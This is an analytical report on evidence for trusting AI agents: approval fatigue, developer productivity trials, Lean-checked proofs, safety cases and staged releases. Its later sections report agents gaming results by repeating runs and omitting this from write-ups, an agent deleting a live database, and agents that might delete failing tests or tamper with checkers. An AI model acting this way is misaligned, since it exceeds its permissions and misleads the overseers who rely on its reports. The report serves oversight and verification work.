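The 35% and 0.9% figures are both correct, but the lower one understates the agents' performance. Some slowdowns may not have been worth fixing, and an engineer may prefer to write a fix even when the agent's would have worked. Finding 600 causes is also useful in itself. But a company that wants agents to repair its product unsupervised can't rely on the 35%, because it needs to know how many of the 400 proposed fixes would have been correct if engineers had shipped them unchanged.

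### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Records like these ought to determine how much freedom people give an agent, but most users have no such record and go by their own experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could turn on full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%.

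Anthropic found that more experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as learned trust. A new user approves every step, so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users still supervise the agent, but less tediously. Results inside Anthropic fit this reading. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

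There are less favourable explanations. Some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to find the setting. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who lost confidence in the agent early are unlikely to have stayed for 750 sessions, so the most experienced group probably contains a larger share of satisfied users than the newest one.

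Users don't always interrupt an agent because it has made a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, users had most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help. Interrupting also comes too late for an action that takes effect at once. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, make up only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface.

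On the same interface, people also appeared to be involved in fewer of the actions on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), although mistakes are probably hardest to spot in complex tasks. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic found that Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not stop at the right moments.

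The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic takes the smooth increase as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. It also suggests that users' growing trust carries over from one model to the next. That may often be reasonable, because new models are usually better, but an assessor of safety equipment would want evidence that the old version's record applies to the new one before counting it.

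### Approval fatigue

The same behaviour may also reflect inattention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. It reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

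A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of an agent's commands if that share were harmless and useful. To tell whether reviewers are paying attention or approving out of habit, someone has to know which commands they should have refused.

Anthropic arranged a test with 1,053 paid testers. An outside vendor gave them coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

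The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue. It may also partly reflect which testers reached their fiftieth request, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer guarding a live database might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the study, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that fatigue is real and that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks through malicious instructions.

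Even if attentive professionals refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half. How much a supervised record differs from the agent's own therefore depends on the reviewers. With a reviewer who catches nine failures in ten, the combined record has a tenth as many failures as the agent's own. A reviewer who refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands reduces the harm by less than a seventh, so the supervised record is close to the unsupervised one. A team has to test its reviewers to know how much they catch. It could do this as Anthropic did, by occasionally adding a harmless fake command to the queue and counting how many people stop it.

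Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than because it contains an error, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But the gap suggests that people use their judgment when a decision is infrequent and they can understand what depends on it.

Learned trust and approval fatigue probably both lead people to turn on automatic approval, sometimes in the same person. A developer may do it because the agent has earned their trust or because the requests had become meaningless, and the data doesn't distinguish between the two. The rise from 20% to 40% shows that people give an agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's usage figures don't count the agent's failures, so they can't show whether it deserves that freedom.

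### How well developers judge from experience

Users can misjudge what an agent does for them, so trust that grows with use may be a poor guide. In a randomised trial between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), as METR (2026) restates the result. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to the technology writer Dubach (2026).

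They were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, even though they knew the work well and had just finished it. Speed should be easier to judge than reliability, because a developer experiences every minute of the work. But many of an agent's failures appear weeks later or in someone else's part of the product, and a person who never hears about them will remember the agent as reliable.

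The slowdown finding is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that the trial understated the speedup.

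METR's main reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the trial would have made them do half of their work by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

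A single omission of that kind can hide almost the whole benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial will show no saving.

The study had other problems. Some developers ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while waiting, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others said their work with AI differed in quality, for example in how many tests they wrote. METR therefore calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up, and is redesigning the study. Its options include running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay and setting the tasks itself.

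The outside analysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a 6% speed-up for the whole sample, while the developers reported much larger speed-ups. A second calculation, which uses deliberately generous values to test how much the missing tasks might matter, gives a speed-up of 20%.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast, yet they estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. These answers can be consistent, because people may use AI to quickly do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building a mildly useful dashboard.

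The second trial makes it harder to dismiss developers' own reports. In the 2025 trial, good measurements showed that the developers' impressions were wrong. In the later trial, the tasks on which AI helped most were disproportionately missing from the data, so the true saving may lie between the measured and reported figures. The earlier mistake still shows that confidence and familiarity don't guarantee accurate judgment. A team deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised should count its failures instead of asking users how well it is doing.

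### What developers say about trust

Surveys of trust show more caution than the approval figures. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In 2025, 46% of respondents said they did not trust the output of AI tools, and favourable views of the tools had fallen from 70% to 60%, according to Dubach in *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*. Popescu and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 84% were using AI tools in their development work or planning to. If the 46% and 84% figures are shares of the same group of respondents, at least 30% of that group were using or planning to use tools whose output they did not trust.

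Developers can sensibly use an unreliable tool if they check its work. When a survey asks whether they trust the tool's output, a developer who thinks it is usually wrong and one who thinks it is right 95% of the time but still won't merge anything unread could both answer no. A more useful survey would ask how often respondents check the result, how they check it, and how many errors they found in the last month.

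People who say they are cautious may also still behave carelessly. The people who approve 97% of Claude Code's requests are a different group from the developers surveyed, and were asked about different tools a year later, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a survey records what developers think they should do, or remember doing, and Anthropic's testers presumably didn't think they would approve a dangerous command.

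Stack Overflow, which sponsored the survey, also has a stake in the results, because AI assistants answer many of the questions that programmers used to bring to its site. That is no reason to reject the results. The most informative finding is that 66% of respondents, asked about their frustrations, chose answers that are "almost right". Obviously wrong code fails at once and wastes little time, but code that is almost right can get past a quick reading, and the developer who approved it may count it as one more reason to trust the agent.

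## Checking each output instead of trusting the agent

A developer can accept work from an agent with no track record if the check on that work is complete and independent of the agent. A complete check covers everything the work has to do. If the check is also independent, the agent can pass only by doing the work correctly.

When each output is checked this way, an unreliable agent is slower and more expensive but no more dangerous. If the agent gets one attempt in 100 right, the developer pays for 100 attempts on average and can rely on the one that passes.

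### The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

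Nobody had to read Alpöge's proof, because it is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that is checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code. A small program called the kernel checks a Lean proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules.

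The next day, Lean's users certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

1. **The statement is right.** Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. It requires every zero of the Riemann zeta function to have real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.
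2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two different tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged the checks he ran at MIT. The proof has 175,187 modules and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent checkers accepted all of it, nanoda in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one construction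 in it. Sutherland recorded these results as "declined" because the checkers hadn't found an error.

None of these checks required anyone to know how often Claude, the AI model Alpöge used, gets proofs wrong.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it would compile. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone adds a condition that no numbers satisfy, for example, the theorem becomes trivially true and Lean accepts the proof.

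The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state using definitions that experts had already examined. But when the AI developer Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra, the theorem's statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post says that, in mid-November, its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups among them.

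In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that Lean had confirmed the whole result.

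The formal proof can also differ from the written argument published with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) identifies such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean code still proves its theorem, but anyone reusing an idea from the written version has to check that idea separately.

Engineers have the same problem with specifications, as the Patriot missile system's failure at Dhahran showed.

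### Bugs in the checker and access to the check

Proof checkers are programs, so they can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. It was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). An outdated version of nanoda accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug that the current version no longer had. Lean's developers produced a kernel fix within an hour of the bug report.

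Lean users run several checkers because two independent programs are unlikely to have the same bug. Extra checkers may give less protection if they share code. The checker Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had adapted that part of it from the kernel.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, responded to a spike in such bugs by creating con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the checker and its proof of correctness under Breitner's heavy supervision. Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks. Versions of Claude therefore helped to write the Riemann proof, build one of its checkers and run some of the checks.

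The result does not depend on Claude's judgment. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and both that kernel and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, also accepted the Riemann proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

An agent could also try to tamper with the check. A Lean project can run its own code while it compiles, so a malicious one could in principle interfere with the computer checking it. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore exported the Riemann proof as inert data and ran the checkers on that. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked, but the precaution takes little effort.

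A coding agent that can edit a project's tests can make the test suite pass by deleting a failing test. A team can prevent this by running its own copy of the tests on a machine the agent can't reach, much as SWE-bench keeps its grading tests hidden from the agent.

### Rebuilding a game from its finished program

Most software has no check as strong as Lean's, but old video games are an exception. Companies usually sell games as compiled programs, without the source code. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains "matching decompilation", in which someone writes new source code and compiles it with the original tools and settings. The new code passes only if the result matches the original program byte for byte.

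An agent can repeat this check for hours without a person. Chris Lewis, who rebuilds Nintendo 64 games, describes his method in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*. A script scores the remaining functions, gives Claude the easiest one to attempt, and then calls Claude again for the next one. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that by October 2026, agents had made the work so easy that one hobbyist community closed.

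Comparing bytes fully checks what the program does, because identical bytes behave identically, but an agent could match every byte with source code that nobody can maintain. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Lewis writes that a good match should also look like something a developer of the period would plausibly have written.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that lacked such a check and went wrong in the opposite way. The project spent three months using agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic, removed parts as unnecessary, and replaced simple memory lookups with a method that was orders of magnitude slower.

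The reviewer could compare the new code with the original game. But Heumann's team also wanted to modernise the code, so some differences were intentional, and nobody had defined which ones were acceptable. When an agent explained a difference in a comment, the reviewer tended to accept the explanation without checking it against the original. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic pass-or-fail check of whether each function did the same thing as the original.

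### An engineering analysis at an aerospace company

Most engineering work has no original to compare the output with, so engineers rely on partial checks and their own judgment. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) tested an agent on such work at GKN Aerospace's engine division in Sweden. All three are at Chalmers University of Technology, and Pradas Gómez also works for GKN.

The task concerned a structural part at the rear of a jet engine. The engine's manufacturer had changed a neighbouring part and supplied new figures for the forces, or loads, on GKN's component. GKN's engineers then had to calculate whether the component was still strong enough. Its shape and the method of analysis stayed the same, but the new data differed from the previous delivery in four ways:

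| Difference | Previous delivery | New delivery | Effect on a fixed script |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format | JSON | YAML | The script can't read the file |
| Units | Metric | Imperial | Wrong results without a warning |
| Names of connection points | Port and starboard | Right and left | A later simulation fails |
| Correction to forces along one axis | None | Multiply by 1.04 | Wrong results without a warning |

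An unreadable file is a nuisance, but someone notices it. A script that reads pounds of force as newtons gives the component less than a quarter of its real load. Leaving out the correction makes some forces about 4% too low, which could be harder to spot because the results would still look plausible.

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, read the task description and GKN's written procedure, inspected the files, planned the steps and wrote a short program to process the data. Established tools did the engineering calculations. A program that GKN maintains processed the loads, and the simulation package ANSYS performed the structural analysis. An engineer supervised and made the final judgment.

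This division of work guards against errors in the calculations but not in the inputs. A verified tool will correctly process a force that is 4% too low, so someone still has to check the agent's inputs.

Two engineers tried the agent on the first stage, preparing the loads. One approved its seven-step plan and checked the results at the end, while the other asked for one step at a time and inspected each result. They finished with identical files. Pradas Gómez and colleagues then had the agent work alone ten times on a longer version that included building and running the simulation. The agent's connection to the computing server was a mock-up.

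An expert at the company defined the correct results in advance, then read the full log and results of every run. The agent handled all four differences correctly each time. In another test, it had instructions to stop if the data didn't fit the procedure, and it stopped in all ten runs.

An agent that succeeds in ten out of ten runs could still have a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Pradas Gómez and colleagues make the same calculation using standards for aerospace materials. It takes 29 successes in a row to support a 90% success rate, and 299 to support 99%. To limit the cost, they recommend at least ten runs before deployment, and more for critical work or agents with greater autonomy.

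All ten runs used the same inputs, so they can't show whether the agent would notice a fifth kind of difference. During development, Pradas Gómez and colleagues had also corrected faulty tool descriptions, dealt with company documents that contradicted each other, and moved to larger models when smaller ones made mistakes. The result is therefore evidence about one carefully prepared system on one task. The researchers recommend repeating the tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or documents change.

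An AI model was also tried as a judge, and its verdicts matched the expert's every time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent did the task correctly in every run, so a judge that approved everything would also have matched the expert. A better test would include some faulty runs and count how many the judge rejected.

During development, Pradas Gómez and colleagues noticed that once a second agent had approved the first one's work, they were more tempted to accept it, and they read the conclusion before examining the steps. They suggest planting errors for engineers to find, just as airports insert fake threats into baggage scans. They haven't yet tested this on engineers.

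### Conditions nobody tested

A check can test the right requirement and still miss an error that appears only under conditions nobody tried. Suppose an agent designs a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. The circuit has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, or about 18 billion billion. Simulating all of them at a billion per second would take about 585 years, so a team that relies on simulation can test only a tiny share.

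For a circuit this simple, established verification tools can avoid the problem by proving that the new design gives the same output as a trusted one for every pair of inputs. The team could then accept the design's arithmetic even if it had never used the agent before, but it would still have to check the circuit's speed and power consumption.

A complete processor is much harder to verify because its behaviour also depends on what it has already done. Engineers can prove some properties, for example that two units never write to the same place at once, and test much of the remaining behaviour in simulation. An agent that designs processors therefore needs a good track record as well as thorough checks on each design.

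### Errors that remain after a 95% check

If a check is incomplete, the agent's own failure rate still matters. Suppose a check passes all correct outputs and catches 95% of faulty ones. For 1,000 outputs, the results depend heavily on who or what produced them:

| Correct before the check | Faulty before the check | Faulty outputs that pass | All outputs that pass | Faulty share of those that pass |
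|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 0.5 | 990.5 | 0.05% |
| 900 | 100 | 5 | 905 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 525 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 900 | 45 | 145 | 31% |

The check is the same in every row, but a passing output from the worst agent is about 600 times as likely to be faulty as one from the best. A team that has used the check successfully with a good agent can't assume it will be enough for a new agent.

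An incomplete check is more likely to let a faulty output through when the agent can retry. Suppose an agent can't do a certain task at all, and each new faulty attempt has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes within 20 attempts is 64%. The team may see only the attempt that passed. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk, and a complete check removes it.

Adding a second check that also catches 95% of errors could cut the five faulty outputs in the second row to one in every 4,000 outputs, but only if the two checks tend to miss different errors. Suppose a shop applies discounts before tax, but an agent misreads the requirement and writes code that applies them after tax. If the agent also writes the tests, they will check for the same wrong price and the code will pass. A second model, even one from another company, may misread the requirement in the same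 way, as Kelly and colleagues' results suggest.

### When checking the result is too late

Checking an agent's finished work is useful only if the check can happen before the work takes effect. GKN's engineers could inspect the load files before anyone relied on them. When Replit's agent deleted a live database in 2025, comparing the database with its earlier state would have revealed the deletion, but only after the data was gone.

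Irreversible actions need to be checked before they run, and a command is often harder to judge than its result. Suppose an agent proposes to delete all inactive customers. The command may look harmless to a reviewer who expects it to remove 40 records, but it would remove 40,000 because the database marks new customers as inactive until their first order.

The team can have the agent run the command on a copy of the database first. A program then counts the missing records, and the team applies the command to the real database only if the number is right. This lets the team check the command's result instead of the command itself, provided that the copy matches the real data closely enough. Backups also help, although they can't restore anything added since the last one. The simplest protection is to give the agent an account without permission to delete data.

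### Agents' reports on their own work

Relying on an agent's description of what it did is risky, though tempting when checking is slow or expensive. Owen and Bye (2026) show why in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* For the research group Epoch AI, they gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better method for a late stage of training AI models. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

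GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both overstated their results because they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation.

An agent that reports only its best run can make a useless method look like an improvement. If the method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

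Records of the two models' work show that both recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In the final write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but someone who read only the write-ups would have been misled.

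The write-ups also exaggerated how original the methods were. They contained few direct falsehoods but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training, and didn't mention where the idea came from. Checking each sentence for accuracy wouldn't have revealed these omissions. Owen and Bye had to examine the experiments and the models' working records, which reduced the benefit of having an agent do the research.

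*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) describes an earlier trial in which experts were also unconvinced. Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

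## How tests, simulation and operating history are combined before release

Developers rarely have one piece of evidence that can justify a release by itself. They may have 500 passed tests, a million simulated runs and six months of supervised use, each with gaps that the others might fill. Safety engineers combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

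### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system, job and setting. The developer uses arguments to divide that claim into smaller, testable ones, each of which needs its own evidence. A good case also lists the conditions under which the developer would withdraw the claim.

Suppose a driverless car company claims that its cars will illegally pass a stopped school bus in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. The car has to recognise the bus and its flashing lights, then stop and stay stopped. The company tests the stopping in 3,000 varied simulated encounters and finds no violations, which is just enough by the 3/p rule. It tests the recognition in 50 track tests with a real bus, because simulated camera images may differ from real ones.

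Setting out the argument this way shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim. Fifty track tests without a miss support only a recognition failure rate below 6%, far short of the claimed one in 1,000. The company has to show that its simulated images are realistic enough to count as evidence, collect many more real encounters, or make a weaker claim. It might also agree in advance to withdraw the claim if it changes the recognition software or moves to a city whose buses use different signals.

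Doubts about separate claims add up. If a company needs two claims to be true and is 95% confident in each, it can count on only 90% confidence that both are true.

A safety case can also include a benchmark score, but only with an argument connecting the score to the stated use. For example, an agent's 80% score on SWE-bench Verified is some evidence of how well it fixes small Python bugs, but anyone who cites it for database changes has to explain why it applies.

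### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules built around the safety case. According to the session report in *ADS* (2026), on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, 12 parties voted for the global version, including the United States, China and the European Union. Three countries abstained.

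The global version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template that each country can choose to put into law. UN Regulation No. 185 has nearly the same content but binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea are expected to apply it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

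A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to Regulation No. 185. The regulation will therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

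Both versions cover systems that do all of the driving in at least some conditions. A manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's guide to the draft, describes the main requirements:

1. The manufacturer runs a safety management system covering development, production and use, with regular internal and external audits.
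2. It tests the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.
3. It shows that these test methods, including its simulators, are credible.
4. It submits a safety case for stated operating conditions, such as the area, road types, speeds, weather and traffic.
5. It monitors the cars in service, investigates safety problems and reports them to the authorities.

An audit can establish who has the power to stop a release and what engineers do with a fault report. The UN rules combine it with evidence about the car itself because an audit can't show that the car drives well. Littlewood and Strigini made the same criticism of certifying aircraft software on the basis of good engineering practice.

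The authority reviewing a safety case can also run its own tests. Proposals for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let it choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the stated operating conditions. If a car crashes during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the cause and, if the driving system contributed, show how it had dealt with the problem. According to another proposal, no single measure can show that the tests covered enough.

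In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan told the UN working group that the cause of a failure may be difficult to find when one AI model does everything from recognising objects to steering, and that such a system's behaviour is difficult to reproduce. Teams that use AI agents have both problems.

After release, manufacturers must quickly notify authorities of critical events and periodically report wider trends. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants any American version of these rules to require manufacturers to report miles driven as well.

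Near misses can give an earlier warning than crashes. The European Commission presented the same working group with research based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a coding agent, the equivalent of a near miss might be a command that a filter blocked or a change that a maintainer had to repair before merging.

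### What a manufacturer must show about its simulator

According to UN News, virtual testing tools must "meet strict credibility criteria". An amendment from June 2026 clarifies part of this by requiring manufacturers to "document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations", according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A toolchain is the simulator together with the programs that supply its data and process its results.

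According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft also requires manufacturers to record the simulator's assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no required level of realism, but the simulator's quality must be in proportion to the risk. London works for a company that sells driving simulators, and his title overstates the rules' force in countries that treat them as a template.

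These records affect which simulated results a manufacturer can use. Suppose track tests show that a simulator underestimates braking distances by up to 5% on dry roads. If a simulated car brakes for 40 metres and stops one metre short of a pedestrian, the run can't count as a pass, because the real car might need 42 metres. It could still count if the car stopped five metres short. The manufacturer can't use either result as evidence about wet roads until it has compared the simulator with real braking in the wet.

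The same discipline would help teams that test agents with simulated customers. They might record that the simulator represents only polite customers who give complete information, so that nobody uses its results to predict how the agent handles vague or angry ones.

### Why the rules have few fixed pass marks

One of the working group's chairs told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Sidley quotes a typical requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This requirement is strict, but it does not specify how many tests a manufacturer must run to show compliance.

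The rules are flexible, which helps them fit different legal systems. In the EU, an authority approves a vehicle before sale, while in the US, manufacturers certify their own. London suggests that the rules set no accuracy threshold for simulators because their results depend so much on how engineers configure them.

Fixed tests also have weaknesses, as the coding benchmarks showed. Manufacturers could tune their cars to a published list of manoeuvres, and a list suited to robotaxis in Phoenix would omit much of what a lorry meets on a motorway. A minimum mileage would apply more generally, but it would have to be hundreds of millions of miles, which is too much to demand before release.

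The required standard of driving is hard to quantify because nobody knows the crash rate of competent and careful drivers. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard and favors no single approach. Consumer Reports objects that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. That criticism seems fair, because two authorities could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and under Regulation No. 185 the more lenient authority's approval would also count in the other's country.

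### Waymo's own safety case

Waymo has published its method for deciding whether its cars are ready. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) makes "absence of unreasonable risk" the overall goal. In slides on the method, Waymo's Trent Victor divides hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the system's design, such as a sensor with no backup. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives. Operational hazards come from running the service, for example when a stationary car blocks a fire engine.

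For behavioural hazards, Favarò and colleagues consider how severe a collision could be and the car's role in the conflict. Severity matters because the overall crash rate could fall while serious crashes became more common, if the cars avoided enough minor ones.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) sets out 12 criteria for readiness and says the industry has no consensus on how to make the case that a system is ready. Waymo describes a cycle for software updates in which its Critic program flags poor driving on real trips, engineers train the software on better alternatives, and the simulator tests the result. Waymo releases the new version only when it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

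The school bus fault is a hard test of this process because most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo's fix. If NHTSA finds the fix inadequate, either Waymo's tests missed the remaining fault or the company knew about it and judged the risk acceptable. Better tests would address only the first problem. Waymo also sets the criteria and decides whether it has met them, so its record on the road is the strongest outside check on its safety case.

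### Staged release in Utah

A developer can also release a system in stages, using the results of each stage to decide whether to begin the next. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Oversight loosens as the pilot progresses, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

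| Patients | What a physician does | Upper bound if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% after 500 patients |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The bounds are at 95% confidence. They assume that physicians review every case up to the 500th and notice every error. They also assume that any prescription a physician corrects counts as an AI error, even though the patient received the right treatment.

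Even if the first stage is perfect, patients can still be harmed in the next one. At an error rate of 3%, the 400 patients in the second stage would receive about 12 wrong prescriptions before a physician reviewed them. The short list of treatments makes this risk easier to accept, since a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug.

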